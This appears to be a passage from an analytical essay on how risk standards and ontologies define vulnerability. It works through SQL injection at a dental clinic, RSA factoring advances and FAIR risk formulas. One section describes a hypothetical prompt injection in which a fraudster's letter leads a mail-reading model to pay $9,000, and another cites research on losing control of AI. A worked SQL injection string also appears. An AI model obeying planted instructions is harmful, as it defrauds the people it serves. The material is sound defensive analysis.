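Medical ethicists have had a similar argument about which people count as vulnerable. Guidelines tell doctors and researchers to take special care of vulnerable people. Some ethicists say that everyone is vulnerable, because all human bodies are frail and all people depend on others. Critics object that a label that fits everyone can't justify special care for anyone, and they reserve the word for people whose circumstances put them at more than ordinary risk.

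In *Resolving the Conflict* (2014), Angela Martin, Nicolas Tavaglione and Samia Hurst tried to reconcile the two sides, whose quarrel they considered a "pseudo-problem". They argued that vulnerability is a permanent, intrinsic disposition of every being with interests in its own welfare or agency, and that only how likely it is to manifest varies. On this view, a patient who can't understand the doctor is as vulnerable in the basic sense as one who can, but is more likely to come to harm and so deserves extra protection.

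In a 2017 reply to them, Frédérick Armstrong agrees that vulnerability is a disposition but follows McKitrick in calling it extrinsic. Armstrong distinguishes vulnerability from fragility. A glass is equally fragile in a padded box and at the edge of a table, but people would call it vulnerable only at the edge. A plastic cup there would be neither fragile nor vulnerable. Vulnerability therefore requires certain intrinsic properties but also depends on the surroundings.

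In Armstrong's main example, everyone has an interest in speaking to a doctor in their native language. Members of a linguistic minority are vulnerable in this respect. People in a community where everyone speaks the same language have the same interest, but it would be a stretch to call them vulnerable. Whether the example works depends on how unlikely harm must be before someone no longer counts as vulnerable. Martin, Tavaglione and Hurst could answer that the second group is vulnerable too, with a likelihood of harm close to zero. ISO's definition would support this answer because it sets no minimum likelihood.

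Some harms seem to come entirely from within. After colleagues mentioned brain aneurysms, Armstrong withdrew a sentence saying that vulnerability depends wholly on extrinsic properties, and conceded that some vulnerabilities in the everyday sense are intrinsic. Armstrong sets these aside as uninteresting for moral and political theory because nobody can predict or prevent them. That would be a poor reason in engineering, where safety assessors worry about unpredictable internal failures.

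Armstrong also has a moral reason for insisting on circumstances. If vulnerability were intrinsic, a woman's vulnerability to sexism would seem to result from something about her instead of from how other people behave. Similarly, a register that lists only the properties of a technical product can make its maker look responsible for a danger its buyer created.

### Dispositions and roles

Database designers have to settle such questions to decide where each entry belongs. Many use the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a general classification of the things that exist, which helps different databases sort their contents in the same way. BFO separates dispositions from roles. A disposition depends on its bearer's physical make-up, so the bearer must change physically to lose it. A role depends on circumstances that the bearer need not have been in, and the bearer can lose it without any physical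 change. For example, an orange has a disposition to dry out in the sun, and if a jury names it the best at a fruit show, it also has the role of winner.

BFO therefore rules out extrinsic dispositions by definition. McKitrick's city would have a disposition to collapse under bombs, and any property it lost when its defenses came on would have to be a role. BFO can classify both properties, but this doesn't refute McKitrick, because its definition of "disposition" is a choice about how to use the word.

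Donato and Barton (2025), in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, apply the distinction to a man called Paul who walks under an unstable ceiling. The instability is a disposition that the ceiling would have even if the room were empty. When Paul stands underneath and wants to stay unhurt, the ceiling also acquires the role of being a hazard to him. It loses this role if Paul leaves or stops caring about injury. If he also wants to keep his clothes clean, the ceiling acquires a second role. For Paul's enemy Vladimir, who would like to see him crushed, the situation is an opportunity rather than a risk. The risk to Paul exists whether or not he knows about the instability, because it depends on what he wants to avoid, not on what he believes.

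Donato and Barton conclude that risks are roles. An earlier proposal by Grenier and Barton identified the risk with the instability itself, for as long as somebody finds the possible collapse undesirable. On that proposal, the instability can stop being a risk and continue to exist, just as a person continues to exist after growing out of childhood. Donato and Barton prefer roles partly because Paul wants to avoid injury, which is what happens when the role is realized, and has nothing against collapsing ceilings as such.

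Their analysis is about risk, not vulnerability, but the instability closely resembles what ISO would call the ceiling's vulnerability. The hazard role covers what ISO calls an "event" and a "consequence". Applying the scheme to AI would take more work, because a BFO disposition must belong to a material object, and Donato and Barton leave open whether everything involved in a cyberattack is a material object.

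### Intrinsic properties and other people's objectives

ISO's definition makes a vulnerability depend on people's objectives as well as on intrinsic properties, as the example of the unwanted shed showed. Suppose two companies run identical chatbots, and a persistent user can get either one to reveal its standing instructions. The first company has published its instructions and doesn't mind, but the second has put confidential prices in them. The tendency to reveal instructions leads to a consequence only at the second company, so it seems to be a vulnerability only there, even though the software is the same.

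The broad reading of "can lead to" would make it a vulnerability at both companies, since the first might one day put secrets in its instructions. But that reading would also make almost every property a vulnerability, because there is usually some possible owner it would harm.

Grenier and Barton's treatment of the ceiling suggests a better reading, in which the property is intrinsic but whether it counts as a vulnerability depends on its surroundings. Both chatbots have the same tendency, but it is a vulnerability only where somebody stands to lose by it. This fits ISO's definition of vulnerability as the underlying properties, which philosophers call a causal basis. For example, the wood's dryness is intrinsic even if McKitrick is right that the house's susceptibility to fire is extrinsic.

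The city burned because of its buildings and because nobody was defending it, but on this reading of ISO's definition, only the buildings can go into the register as a vulnerability. Golpayegani and colleagues removed the word "intrinsic" from their definition for AI, which lets an assessor enter both.

### One model in two settings

An AI model is convenient for testing whether a vulnerability lies in a system or in its surroundings, because a computer can copy the model exactly. Suppose a firm installs the same weights on two machines. The first has no network connection, and an employee uses it to summarize letters. The second reads the firm's incoming mail and can pay invoices. In a letter to the firm, a fraudster tells the reader to transfer $9,000, and both copies of the model treat this as an instruction. The first writes a strange summary, which the employee deletes, while the second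 sends the money.

Lewis and Park would find the same disposition in both copies, a tendency to obey instructions in the material they read. McKitrick and Armstrong could agree and still say that only the second copy is vulnerable to theft. The boundary reply works well here. The deployed system consists of the model with its tools and permissions, so the two systems are not duplicates and the difference between them is intrinsic. The firm also controls everything inside this wider boundary, unlike the mayor whose city depends on foreign defenses.

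Researchers draw the line between a system and its surroundings in different places. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, studied how people might lose control of advanced AI systems. They class a system's capabilities and propensities as "intrinsic" factors, and its deployment context, affordances and permissions as "extrinsic" ones. Affordances are the resources and opportunities, such as a payment tool, that let a system affect the world, and permissions limit how it may use them. They focus on the extrinsic factors because researchers still understand little about how the intrinsic ones contribute to a loss of control. Among other measures, they recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task.

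This advice is sound on any theory of dispositions. A firm that can't remove a tendency from the model can still take away the payment tool. However, their labels make the payment tool extrinsic, so an assessor who combined those labels with ISO's definition would have to leave it off the list of vulnerabilities. An assessor who drew the boundary around the deployed system would include it. The facts are the same in both cases, so assessors should state in the register what the "system" contains before they call anything intrinsic.

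Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability" that society may reach, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control once something, such as a malfunction, triggers it. Here society is the vulnerable system and the AI system is part of its surroundings, so even the model's intrinsic properties are extrinsic to society.

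### A cipher that did not change

Redrawing the boundary helps much less with RSA, a widely used method for encrypting data and signing documents. As Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains, an RSA key comes from two large secret prime numbers. The owner multiplies them and publishes the product. The system is secure because recovering the primes from the product, a task called factoring, is extremely hard. Cryptographers measure key length in bits, and a longer key is harder to factor.

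In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures for 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys with less computation than before. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes such keys as a legacy technology and reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. The gain was limited. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that DeepMind cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5 and that a single forgery took four billion queries.

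Attackers with large budgets could already forge some 1024-bit signatures. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes an earlier method that took 1,380 core-years (one processor core running for 1,380 years). It worked only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that most real systems add.

A 1024-bit key that a bank created in 2010 was the same number before and after DeepMind's discovery, so the later key counts as a duplicate of the earlier one. If it became more vulnerable in November 2026, its vulnerability is extrinsic. Similarly, nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for more than a thousand years until scholars learned how in the 1820s, although the carvings themselves had not changed.

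There is a strong case for the traditional view that a vulnerability lies in the system. Security researchers say that they find vulnerabilities, which suggests that the vulnerabilities were already there. DeepMind's methods depend only on the mathematics of the number, so they would have worked on the bank's key in 2010 if anyone had known them. The same could be said of an attack on HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found the attack, which halves HAWK's "effective keysize". It is natural to say that HAWK had always been weaker than people thought.

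But this answer makes every RSA key vulnerable, because someone with unlimited time could factor a key of any length by trying one number after another. It therefore doesn't distinguish a 1024-bit key from a 2048-bit one. A defender of the traditional view can distinguish them by the number of steps that the fastest possible method would need, which is intrinsic to the key. But nobody knows what the fastest possible method is, so assessors have to use the fastest one discovered so far, which depends on what people know and so isn't intrinsic to the key.

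Computing power raises the same problem without any new mathematics. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long. Newsroom America attributes the result to coordinating computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. We would describe this as gathering enough machines to factor the number, not as discovering a hidden flaw in it.

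Park's definition fits the cipher worst because it requires both objects in an interaction to change. Park therefore denies that Saturn has a disposition to be seen, since Saturn stays the same when an astronomer looks at it. A key also stays the same when someone factors it, as does a secret file when a spy reads it. On Park's definition, the key would have no disposition to be broken and the file would have no disposition to be read, so many of the vulnerabilities that security specialists care about would not be dispositions.

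The bank also cannot solve the problem by moving its system boundary. Attackers' knowledge changed, and a system that included that knowledge would contain the risk source. The bank may not learn of the change. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that at the end of November 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was examining unconfirmed claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. If a laboratory had an unpublished method for breaking RSA-2048, then on McKitrick's view the bank's longer keys would be vulnerable only to that laboratory, and inspecting the keys would not reveal the vulnerability.

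### What to write in the register

The positions lead to different entries for the same facts:

| Position | The city | The model with mail and payments | The 1024-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability is intrinsic (Lewis, Park on the city) | Buildings that burn when bombs hit them, whether the defenses are on or off | The tendency to obey instructions in letters, with the same entry for the offline copy | The key's length, as a weakness it has had since its creation |
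| Vulnerability can be extrinsic (McKitrick, Armstrong) | The buildings and the lack of working defenses, from the day the operators leave | The tendency together with the payment tool, with no entry for theft from the offline copy | The key's length together with the methods and computing power that attackers have, with a date |
| The boundary should be wider | The defense system's off switch, as a fault of the defended city | The payment tool and its permissions, as parts of the deployed system | Nothing new, because the change happened among attackers |
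| The danger is a role (Donato and Barton) | The buildings' disposition to burn, and separately the residents who want to keep their homes | The tendency, and separately the firm that wants to keep its money | The key's mathematical structure, and separately everyone who relies on the signature |

An assessor can keep both entries. The intrinsic entry is useful to whoever can repair the system itself, such as the model's developer, and it stays valid when the system moves to a new setting. It also guards against complacency, because it keeps a weakness on the list even while the system's surroundings protect it. The extrinsic entry is more useful for deciding what to fix this month, but it goes out of date when the surroundings change, even if the system stays the same.

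For that reason, an entry that mentions the surroundings should name whoever controls them. The firm can withdraw the payment tool on its own, while the mayor has to ask a foreign government to give notice before switching off the defenses. No one can promise the bank notice of a new factoring method, so it needs a date for reviewing its keys and a plan for replacing them early.

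## How exploitation turns a vulnerability into an event

A vulnerability cannot produce an event alone. For example, a model that obeys instructions in letters will not send a fraudster money until the fraudster writes to it. *The Common Ontology of Value and Risk* (Sales, Baião and colleagues, 2018) describes what else an event requires. Its ontology, COVER, classifies the things that a description of risk has to mention, such as objects, their dispositions and the events they take part in. *An Ontology of Security from a Risk Treatment Perspective* (Oliveira, Sales and colleagues, 2022) revises COVER and adds a theory of how people prevent events to form the Reference Ontology for Security Engineering (ROSE).

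### The lion at the zoo

Oliveira and colleagues use the example of a lion that attacks visitors at a zoo. The lion has a "threat capability", such as claws that can wound, and the visitors have a vulnerability, such as skin that claws can tear. These are partner dispositions, because a wound requires both something sharp and something soft. While the lion stays in its enclosure, both dispositions exist but neither manifests.

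Suppose a keeper leaves a gate open and the lion walks out. The lion and the visitors are now in the same place, and this situation activates both the lion's disposition to injure with its claws and the visitors' disposition to be injured because their bodies are soft. The attack is a single event that manifests both dispositions. In ROSE, one event directly causes another if it brings about the situation that triggers the other. The lion's walk through the gate therefore directly causes the attack, and the keeper's mistake causes it indirectly.

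In COVER, an event that can cause a loss is a "threat event", and an event that harms somebody's goals is a "loss event". The lion's attack is a threat event, and a visitor's death is a loss event. The two can be almost simultaneous, as when the unstable ceiling collapses and injures Paul in Donato and Barton's example. In other cases there is time to act between them. Oliveira and colleagues describe a woman called Anna whose computer catches malware that would erase her files. The infection is the threat event, and her antivirus software deletes the malware before the loss event, the erasure, can happen.

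The vulnerable thing may not be the thing that gets damaged. Sales and colleagues distinguish the "object at risk", which could be damaged, from the "risk enabler", which only helps make the damage possible. Either can have vulnerabilities. unibz-core's *Terminology*, a glossary for a diagram language that builds on both ontologies, gives the example of a machine whose failure makes a factory lose production. The weakness is in the machine, but the failure may not damage the machine. The source of the threat and the object at risk can also be the same. When a factory worker gets hurt operating a machine because her equipment wasn't sturdy enough, COVER treats the worker as both the threat source and the object at risk, and the equipment as the risk enabler.

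Failed attacks are harder to fit into this scheme. In ROSE, an attack is a kind of threat event, and a threat's source can use its capability only if there is a vulnerability for it to act on. If a burglar rattles a locked door and gives up, no vulnerability was exploited, so on a strict reading there was no threat event and therefore no attack. The owner would still want to know about the attempt. One could describe the rattling as an ordinary action that would have become an attack if the door had opened, but a security team using ROSE for its records would need a separate entry for attempts.

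### A web form and a database

SQL injection, a common way to steal data through a website, has the same structure as the lion's attack. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti et al., 2025) lists it among the events that could stop an information system from serving its purpose, such as letting people make medical appointments.

Suppose a dental clinic has a web page where patients can check their appointments. A patient types in a booking number and a surname. The program behind the page pastes both into a query, which is a request written in the database language SQL, and sends the query to the clinic's database. For a patient called Murphy with booking 4417, the query ends like this:

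`WHERE number = '4417' AND surname = 'Murphy'`

The quotation marks show the database where each piece of the patient's text begins and ends. The database returns every booking that meets the condition, which in this case is one, and the page displays it. A thief now types 0 as the booking number and `x' OR '1'='1` as the surname. The program pastes in the text as usual:

`WHERE number = '0' AND surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

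The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, so the database reads the rest of the thief's text as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, every booking meets the condition. The page then lists the names, phone numbers and treatments of all the clinic's patients.

The vulnerability is that the program pastes in text without keeping it separate from the query. The database has worked correctly, because SQL requires it to return whatever meets the condition. The developer bought it because it runs any well-formed query. Sales and colleagues note that people usually call a disposition a capability when they want the events it enables, and a vulnerability when they don't. In COVER's terms, the patients' records are the object at risk, and the program is an enabler that keeps working as before. Prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction, also depends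 on a system that mixes data with commands.

### How one event leads to the next

The thief may then use the stolen list to phone the patients, pretend to be the clinic's receptionist, mention tomorrow's appointment and ask for a deposit by card. Some patients would pay, because a caller who knows the time of their root canal treatment sounds genuine.

| | The form | The phone call |
|---|---|---|
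| Vulnerability | The program pastes a patient's text into the query | Patients trust a caller who knows about their appointments |
| Risk source | A thief who knows some SQL | The disclosure of the bookings |
| Triggering situation | The form is open to the public, and the thief's text arrives | The thief has the list, and a patient answers the phone |
| Event | The database runs the altered query, and the page discloses every booking | The patient reads out a card number |
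| Consequence | The patients' treatment is no longer private | The patient loses money |

The disclosure is an event in the first column and a risk source in the second, which ISO's vocabulary explicitly allows. ROSE describes this step slightly differently. In ROSE, a threat comes from an object or person that has dispositions, and events have none, so the thief is the source of the threat in both columns. The disclosure gives the thief a new capability, the knowledge needed to sound like the receptionist. In their paper on attack trees, Oliveira and colleagues give the more ordinary example of hackers who acquire their skills through training, which is also an event that leaves someone with a new disposition.

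The disclosure is a loss for the clinic, which had promised confidentiality, and a threat to the patients' savings. An assessor who works only for the clinic might record only the clinic's loss.

A breach at the password manager LastPass had two links of this kind. Oliveira, Sales and colleagues summarize the company's account in *Ontology-based Security Modeling in ArchiMate*. In August 2022, an intruder compromised a software engineer's laptop, used it to enter a development environment and took source code, technical information and some internal secrets. The intruder got no customer data, because the environment didn't contain any. But the stolen information then helped the intruder choose targets for a second incident, so the first was more serious than its direct losses suggested.

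### Whether exploitation needs an attacker

A patient called O'Brien visits the clinic's page and types her surname, so the query ends with `surname = 'O'Brien'`. The database takes O as the whole surname, can't interpret the letters that follow and returns an error. O'Brien doesn't see her appointment and misses it. The vulnerability that the thief used has again led to an event with a consequence, but O'Brien didn't exploit it; the apostrophe in her surname triggered the event.

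COVER and ROSE both apply to her case. Sales and colleagues count both a hacker's attack and an accidental spill of liquid on a computer as threat events. Oliveira and colleagues reserve "attack" for an action caused by an attacker's intention, which they treat as a further disposition required alongside the capability and the vulnerability. The scheme requires a threat capability to pair with the program's vulnerability, so the apostrophe has to have one, though this is an odd way to describe an apostrophe. The scheme is also useful outside security. Duarte (2021), in *An ontological analysis of software system anomalies and their associated risks*, used COVER to analyze the risks from software defects, errors and failures.

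CNSSI 4009, the glossary for US national security systems, distinguishes between exploiting a vulnerability and triggering one. The 2022 wording in NIST's online glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "an actor or event may intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". Since an event can't intend anything, this presumably means that an actor may do either and an event can only trigger.

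In both accounts, a vulnerability can lead to an event without an attacker. However, CNSSI 4009 requires the result to be a security incident or a violation of the system's security policy, and O'Brien's missed appointment may be neither. In ROSE, the event only has to harm somebody's goals. The accounts also use "trigger" differently. In ROSE, a situation triggers every event, including a carefully planned attack, whereas CNSSI 4009 uses "trigger" only for accidents. Oliveira and colleagues use "exploit" loosely, writing that a threat can show itself only if a vulnerability "can be exploited", although they mean this to cover accidents as well.

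One argument for using "exploit" for both is that the same repair to the program would protect the clinic from thieves and from apostrophes typed into the form, so the developer doesn't need to know which to expect. Using one verb may also guard against a common excuse. A manager who associates vulnerabilities only with attackers could leave the form alone because nobody would bother to rob a small dental clinic.

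But using "exploit" for both accidents and attacks hides differences that the clinic needs to know about. Patients with an apostrophe in their name arrive at a fairly steady rate, and they don't adapt their input to do more harm. A thief who sees the same error message can learn from it that the program pastes text into its queries, then try again with the text that does the most damage. Ten years of records about these patients would therefore be a poor guide to how often an attack will happen or how bad it will be. If the clinic's monthly report counted both as exploitation, fifty missed appointments and one stolen patient list would look like 51 incidents of the same kind.

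The choice of remedy also depends on whether a threat is intentional, which is why Oliveira and colleagues required ROSE to separate intentional threats from unintentional ones. In their later work on ArchiMate, a language for diagramming how a business works, they list dissuasion as a way to prevent an attack, for instance with security cameras, and point out that it works only on people who have a goal to give up. Their worked example, in which warning signs reduce accidents in a factory, is less well chosen. The signs may well work, but not by dissuasion in this sense, because the workers had no goal of being injured.

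Some cases lie between attack and accident. A teenager who types in the thief's text to see what happens has exploited the vulnerability, even if they mean no harm, because the act was deliberate. The same is true of a tester whom the clinic pays to try the form. Many thieves use software that automatically sends such text to thousands of websites. The software's owner has probably never heard of the clinic but intends to break into any vulnerable website the software finds, so it is reasonable to call this exploitation too.

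### Four ways to block the event

If an event needs a vulnerability, a partner disposition and a situation that activates them together, people can prevent it by changing any of the three. Oliveira and colleagues define one event as preventing another if it brings about a situation that can't exist at the same time as the situation the other needs. Caging the lion keeps its claws away from the visitors' skin without changing either. Sedating the lion removes its threat capability while it is unconscious.

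People prevent a type of event rather than a particular event. In ROSE, a particular event exists only once it is happening or has happened, so a prevented attack is not an event. The earlier COVER let analysts refer to expected events, much as an airline's reservation system refers to next week's flights. ROSE's stricter view also fits practice, since the clinic can count the suspicious texts that arrive at its form but not the thefts that a repair has prevented, because those thefts never happened.

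Oliveira and colleagues describe four ways to design a countermeasure, and the clinic could use any of them.

The most direct defense is to remove the vulnerability. The developer can rewrite the program to use a parameterized query. The program first sends the database the query with blanks where the patient's text belongs, then sends the text separately to fill them. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats a quotation mark in the text as an ordinary character. It searches for the thief's text as a surname and finds no matching booking, and O'Brien can see her appointment.

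The repair protects only the form that the developer fixed. Oliveira and colleagues make a similar point about fire, where wetting one object doesn't stop another from burning. If the clinic has a second form, used for cancellations, that also pastes text into a query, the thief can use that one instead. An entry in the clinic's register should therefore name the form as well as the type of weakness.

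The clinic could also remove another condition the attack needs. It can't stop thieves from learning the trick, which any introduction to web security explains, but it can restrict their access to the form, for example by requiring patients to log in first. The program would still paste text into the query, but most thieves could no longer send it any. A dishonest patient still could, and so could anyone who had stolen a patient's password.

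Another partner, inside the clinic's own system, is the database account's permission to read every booking. The program connects through this account, and without that permission the altered query could not have returned all the bookings. If the account could read only the logged-in patient's bookings, the thief's text would still change the query but would disclose very little. Restricting the account this way blocks the loss event but leaves the threat event possible.

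A countermeasure can instead add a condition incompatible with something the event requires. Oliveira and colleagues give the example of wetting an object that could catch fire, which must be dry to burn. The clinic could drop the surname box, ask only for a booking number and have the program convert whatever the patient types into a whole number before building the query. A whole number can't contain a quotation mark, so the situation the thief needs can't arise. The clinic would have to make booking numbers long and random, or strangers could guess them.

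It is debatable whether this condition leaves the vulnerability in place. In ROSE's example, flammability is the disposition and dryness is a separate condition it needs, while under ISO's definition the dryness of a timber wall is itself the vulnerability. One assessor could therefore say that the clinic has removed its vulnerability, and another could say that the program still pastes text but the text is now harmless. The second description is safer to record, because the thief's text will work again if a new developer puts the surname box back.

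The last way is to add a mechanism that intervenes when the event is about to happen or has already begun. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts off the current when it rises too high. The clinic could install a filter that blocks any reply containing more than one booking. The altered query would still run, but the filter would keep the list from reaching the thief. However, a thief who rewrites the text to request one booking at a time could still collect the whole list slowly.

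In the ArchiMate paper, Oliveira and colleagues also suggest removing the object at risk, which may be the cheapest measure for the clinic. In their example, a company that sells private internet connections stops keeping logs of what its customers do, so nobody can steal them. The clinic could delete patients' phone numbers once their treatment is over. It could also act on the second link of the chain by telling patients that it never takes payment by phone, which would make them less trusting of callers but would not make their bookings private again. Repairing the form prevents the disclosure directly and the fraudulent calls indirectly, as long as the thief has no other way to get the list.

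### Comparison with ISO's risk treatments

ISO's list of risk treatments doesn't name reducing a vulnerability, so the clinic's repair has no obvious place in it, just like the fire retardant on the timber house. Besides the options that change a risk or share it, the edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted lets an organization avoid the activity altogether, take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity, or knowingly retain the risk. Most of the clinic's measures fit somewhere in the list, though not always neatly:

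| What the clinic changes | Measure | Nearest ISO treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerability | Send the query and the patient's text separately | Changing the likelihood |
| A partner outside the system | Require patients to log in | Changing the likelihood, or removing the risk source |
| A partner inside the system | Limit what the program's account can read | Changing the consequences |
| An incompatible condition | Convert the patient's entry into a whole number | Changing the likelihood |
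| An intervening mechanism | Block replies with more than one booking | Changing the consequences |
| The object at risk | Delete old phone numbers | Changing the consequences |
| The activity | Take the form down and answer the phone instead | Avoiding the risk |

Oliveira and colleagues argue that the ISO option of "removing the risk source" is ambiguous. In their lion example, it could mean removing the lion or only its threat capability. More generally, they think "risk source" could refer to the attacker's intention, the object at risk, the enabler or even the vulnerability. In the ArchiMate paper, they therefore list removing a vulnerability as one way to carry out this option.

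That reading fills the gap in ISO's list, and ISO's definition of a risk source is broad enough to allow it, as the dry wood example showed. But the reading fits badly with ISO's definition of vulnerability as susceptibility *to* a risk source, because if the clinic's program were the risk source, it would be susceptible to itself. It is simpler to say that the repair changes the likelihood of a disclosure, as in the table, and to accept that ISO's list doesn't show which part of the system the developer should change.

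The options in ISO's list also overlap. Sedating the lion temporarily removes a risk source and also makes an attack less likely. Oliveira and colleagues also find an overlap between changing the likelihood and changing the consequences. They interpret a consequence as a loss event, so changing the consequences means making certain loss events less likely. This interpretation fits the clinic's filter, which either stops the list from leaving or doesn't. It fits less well for measures that make a loss smaller. If the clinic deletes half of its old records, a theft is as likely as before but affects fewer people. Oliveira and colleagues would have to treat this as making one type of loss less likely and another more likely.

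Some of ISO's treatments don't block the first event. If the clinic buys insurance, thieves can still steal the list, but the insurer pays for the lawyers and for letters to the patients. In ROSE, insurance prevents the later losses that the first one would have caused, such as bankruptcy. Oliveira and colleagues add that insurance works only for goals that a substitute can satisfy. Their example is a space company, which can recover the cost of a lost shuttle from its insurer but can't recover the mission. Insurance can likewise replace the clinic's money, but it can't make the patients' treatment private again. If privacy is the main objective, the clinic should repair the form before it considers insurance.

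Any of these measures can also introduce a new vulnerability. ISO notes that treating a risk can create new risks, and Oliveira and colleagues observe that a security mechanism may have vulnerabilities of its own. For example, the filter must read every reply from the database, so an intruder who took control of it could read the bookings of all the patients who used the form, without typing anything into the form.

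## Degrees of vulnerability and their place in risk calculations

The dental clinic's owner wants to know how urgently the web form needs repair. ISO's definition doesn't help, because it classes things only as susceptible to a risk source or not, without degrees. Security analysts have several ways to quantify susceptibility, but these measure different things, and some of the resulting numbers change even when the system doesn't.

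### Vulnerability as a probability

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) defines vulnerability as the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. A threat event in FAIR can be an attempt that fails. The FAIR Institute's *What Is Vulnerability?* explains that this is a conditional probability, meaning that it assumes a certain type of threat event has happened and asks how likely a loss then is. Multiplying it by the number of such events in a year gives the expected number of losses:

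Loss event frequency = Threat event frequency × Vulnerability

The institute applies this to leaks of confidential information. If an insider misuses their access once in ten years, and a leak follows 25% of the time, the company should expect 0.025 leaks a year, or one every 40 years. If its staff also lose ten laptops a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a leak, it should expect another 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years. The institute's table mistakenly gives this second figure as one leak a year.

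According to the FAIR Institute, NIST's guide to risk assessments lets organizations combine the likelihood of an attempt and the likelihood that it succeeds without multiplying them, for example by taking the larger one or a weighted average. The institute is right that only multiplication gives the likelihood of a loss. If an attempt is 90% likely this year and has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of a loss is 0.9%, but taking the larger figure gives 90%.

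The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* equivalently defines vulnerability as the probability that "threat capability" is greater than "resistance strength". Threat capability is the force that an attacker can apply, including time, resources and technology. Resistance strength is how well a control withstands that force. Suppose the clinic's form has a resistance of 60 on a scale of 100, and 30% of attacks come from people with a capability above 60. The form's vulnerability is then 30%. If someone publishes a free tool that raises half of the weaker attackers above 60, the vulnerability rises to 65%, even though the form itself hasn't changed.

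FAIR's vulnerability therefore differs from the intrinsic properties in ISO's definition. Two clinics with identical forms can have different FAIR vulnerabilities because different people attack them. FAIR's measure is closer to what ISO calls susceptibility, and the Open Group, which maintains the FAIR standard, accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym.

The number also depends on which attempts the analyst counts. Suppose skilled thieves attack the form ten times a year and succeed five times, so its vulnerability is 50%. If crude automated software makes another 990 attempts that all fail, the vulnerability drops to 0.5%, but the clinic still loses its bookings five times a year. FAIR avoids this problem by treating each type of threat event as a separate scenario, so the owner estimates how vulnerable the form is to each kind of attacker instead of one overall figure.

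### Two likelihoods in one chain

Some losses take more than one step, and COVER, the ontology of value and risk, has a separate likelihood for each kind of step. Oliveira and colleagues define the "triggering likelihood" as how likely a type of situation is to trigger a type of event once the situation has come about. The "causal likelihood" is how likely one type of event is to cause another, directly or indirectly. Both apply to types of event, not to particular events.

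At the clinic, the arrival of a thief's text may trigger the disclosure of the bookings, which may in turn cause a phone fraud. Suppose 40 such texts arrive each year, the triggering likelihood is 0.05 and the causal likelihood is 0.25:

40 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.5

The clinic should expect two disclosures a year and one phone fraud every two years. Repairing the form would bring both figures close to zero. If the clinic instead warned its patients and the causal likelihood fell to 0.05, it should expect one fraud every ten years but still two disclosures a year.

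FAIR combines both probabilities into a single number. If the loss event is the fraud, the form's vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%. FAIR's phrase "becomes a loss event" sounds like COVER's causal likelihood, but in COVER the vulnerability has already manifested in a threat event. An analyst who used the causal likelihood of 25% as the vulnerability in a FAIR calculation would overestimate the number of frauds by a factor of 20.

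The second likelihood must also describe the disclosures that really happen. If the thieves who can break into the form are also unusually convincing on the phone, a causal likelihood based on thieves in general will be too low.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Including the size of the loss gives a formula that US agencies have used to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorism:

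Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If a depot has a 10% chance of an attack this year, an attack has a 50% chance of success, and the loss would be $2 million, the risk is the product of the three, $100,000.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that the formula ignores correlations between its factors and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He also argued that its scores don't show how best to divide a budget and that the risks it calculates don't add up properly.

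Ignoring correlations can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a gang raids each of two warehouses once a year, on a day it picks at random. For half the year, the first warehouse holds goods worth $10 million and keeps its gates open for deliveries, so a raid succeeds 80% of the time. For the other half, it is empty and locked, and raids fail. Its average vulnerability is 40% and its average consequence is $5 million, and multiplying them gives a risk of $2 million. But the goods are there exactly when the gates are open, so the expected loss is $4 million. The second warehouse has a vulnerability of 50% and holds $6 million in goods all year, for a risk of $3 million. Multiplying the averages therefore ranks the second warehouse higher, although the first has the larger expected loss. If the gang watches the first warehouse and picks its day, the expected loss there rises to $8 million.

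Attackers who choose their targets can also respond to the analysis. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical defender whose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking makes it wrong by choosing the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may not work.

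In the main example, the attacker doesn't need to see the defender's analysis. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people, but the defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. An attacker who learns nothing more will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending against both plans saves more lives on average (576,000) than defending only against B (540,000).

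If the attacker can test both plans in advance, an attack happens only when at least one plan will work, a probability of 72%. Brown and Cox call this the case with the lowest risk, because in the others an attack is certain. But every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, up from 60% when the attacker could learn nothing. The threat has fallen from 1 to 0.72 and the vulnerability has risen from 0.6 to 1, although the targets have not changed.

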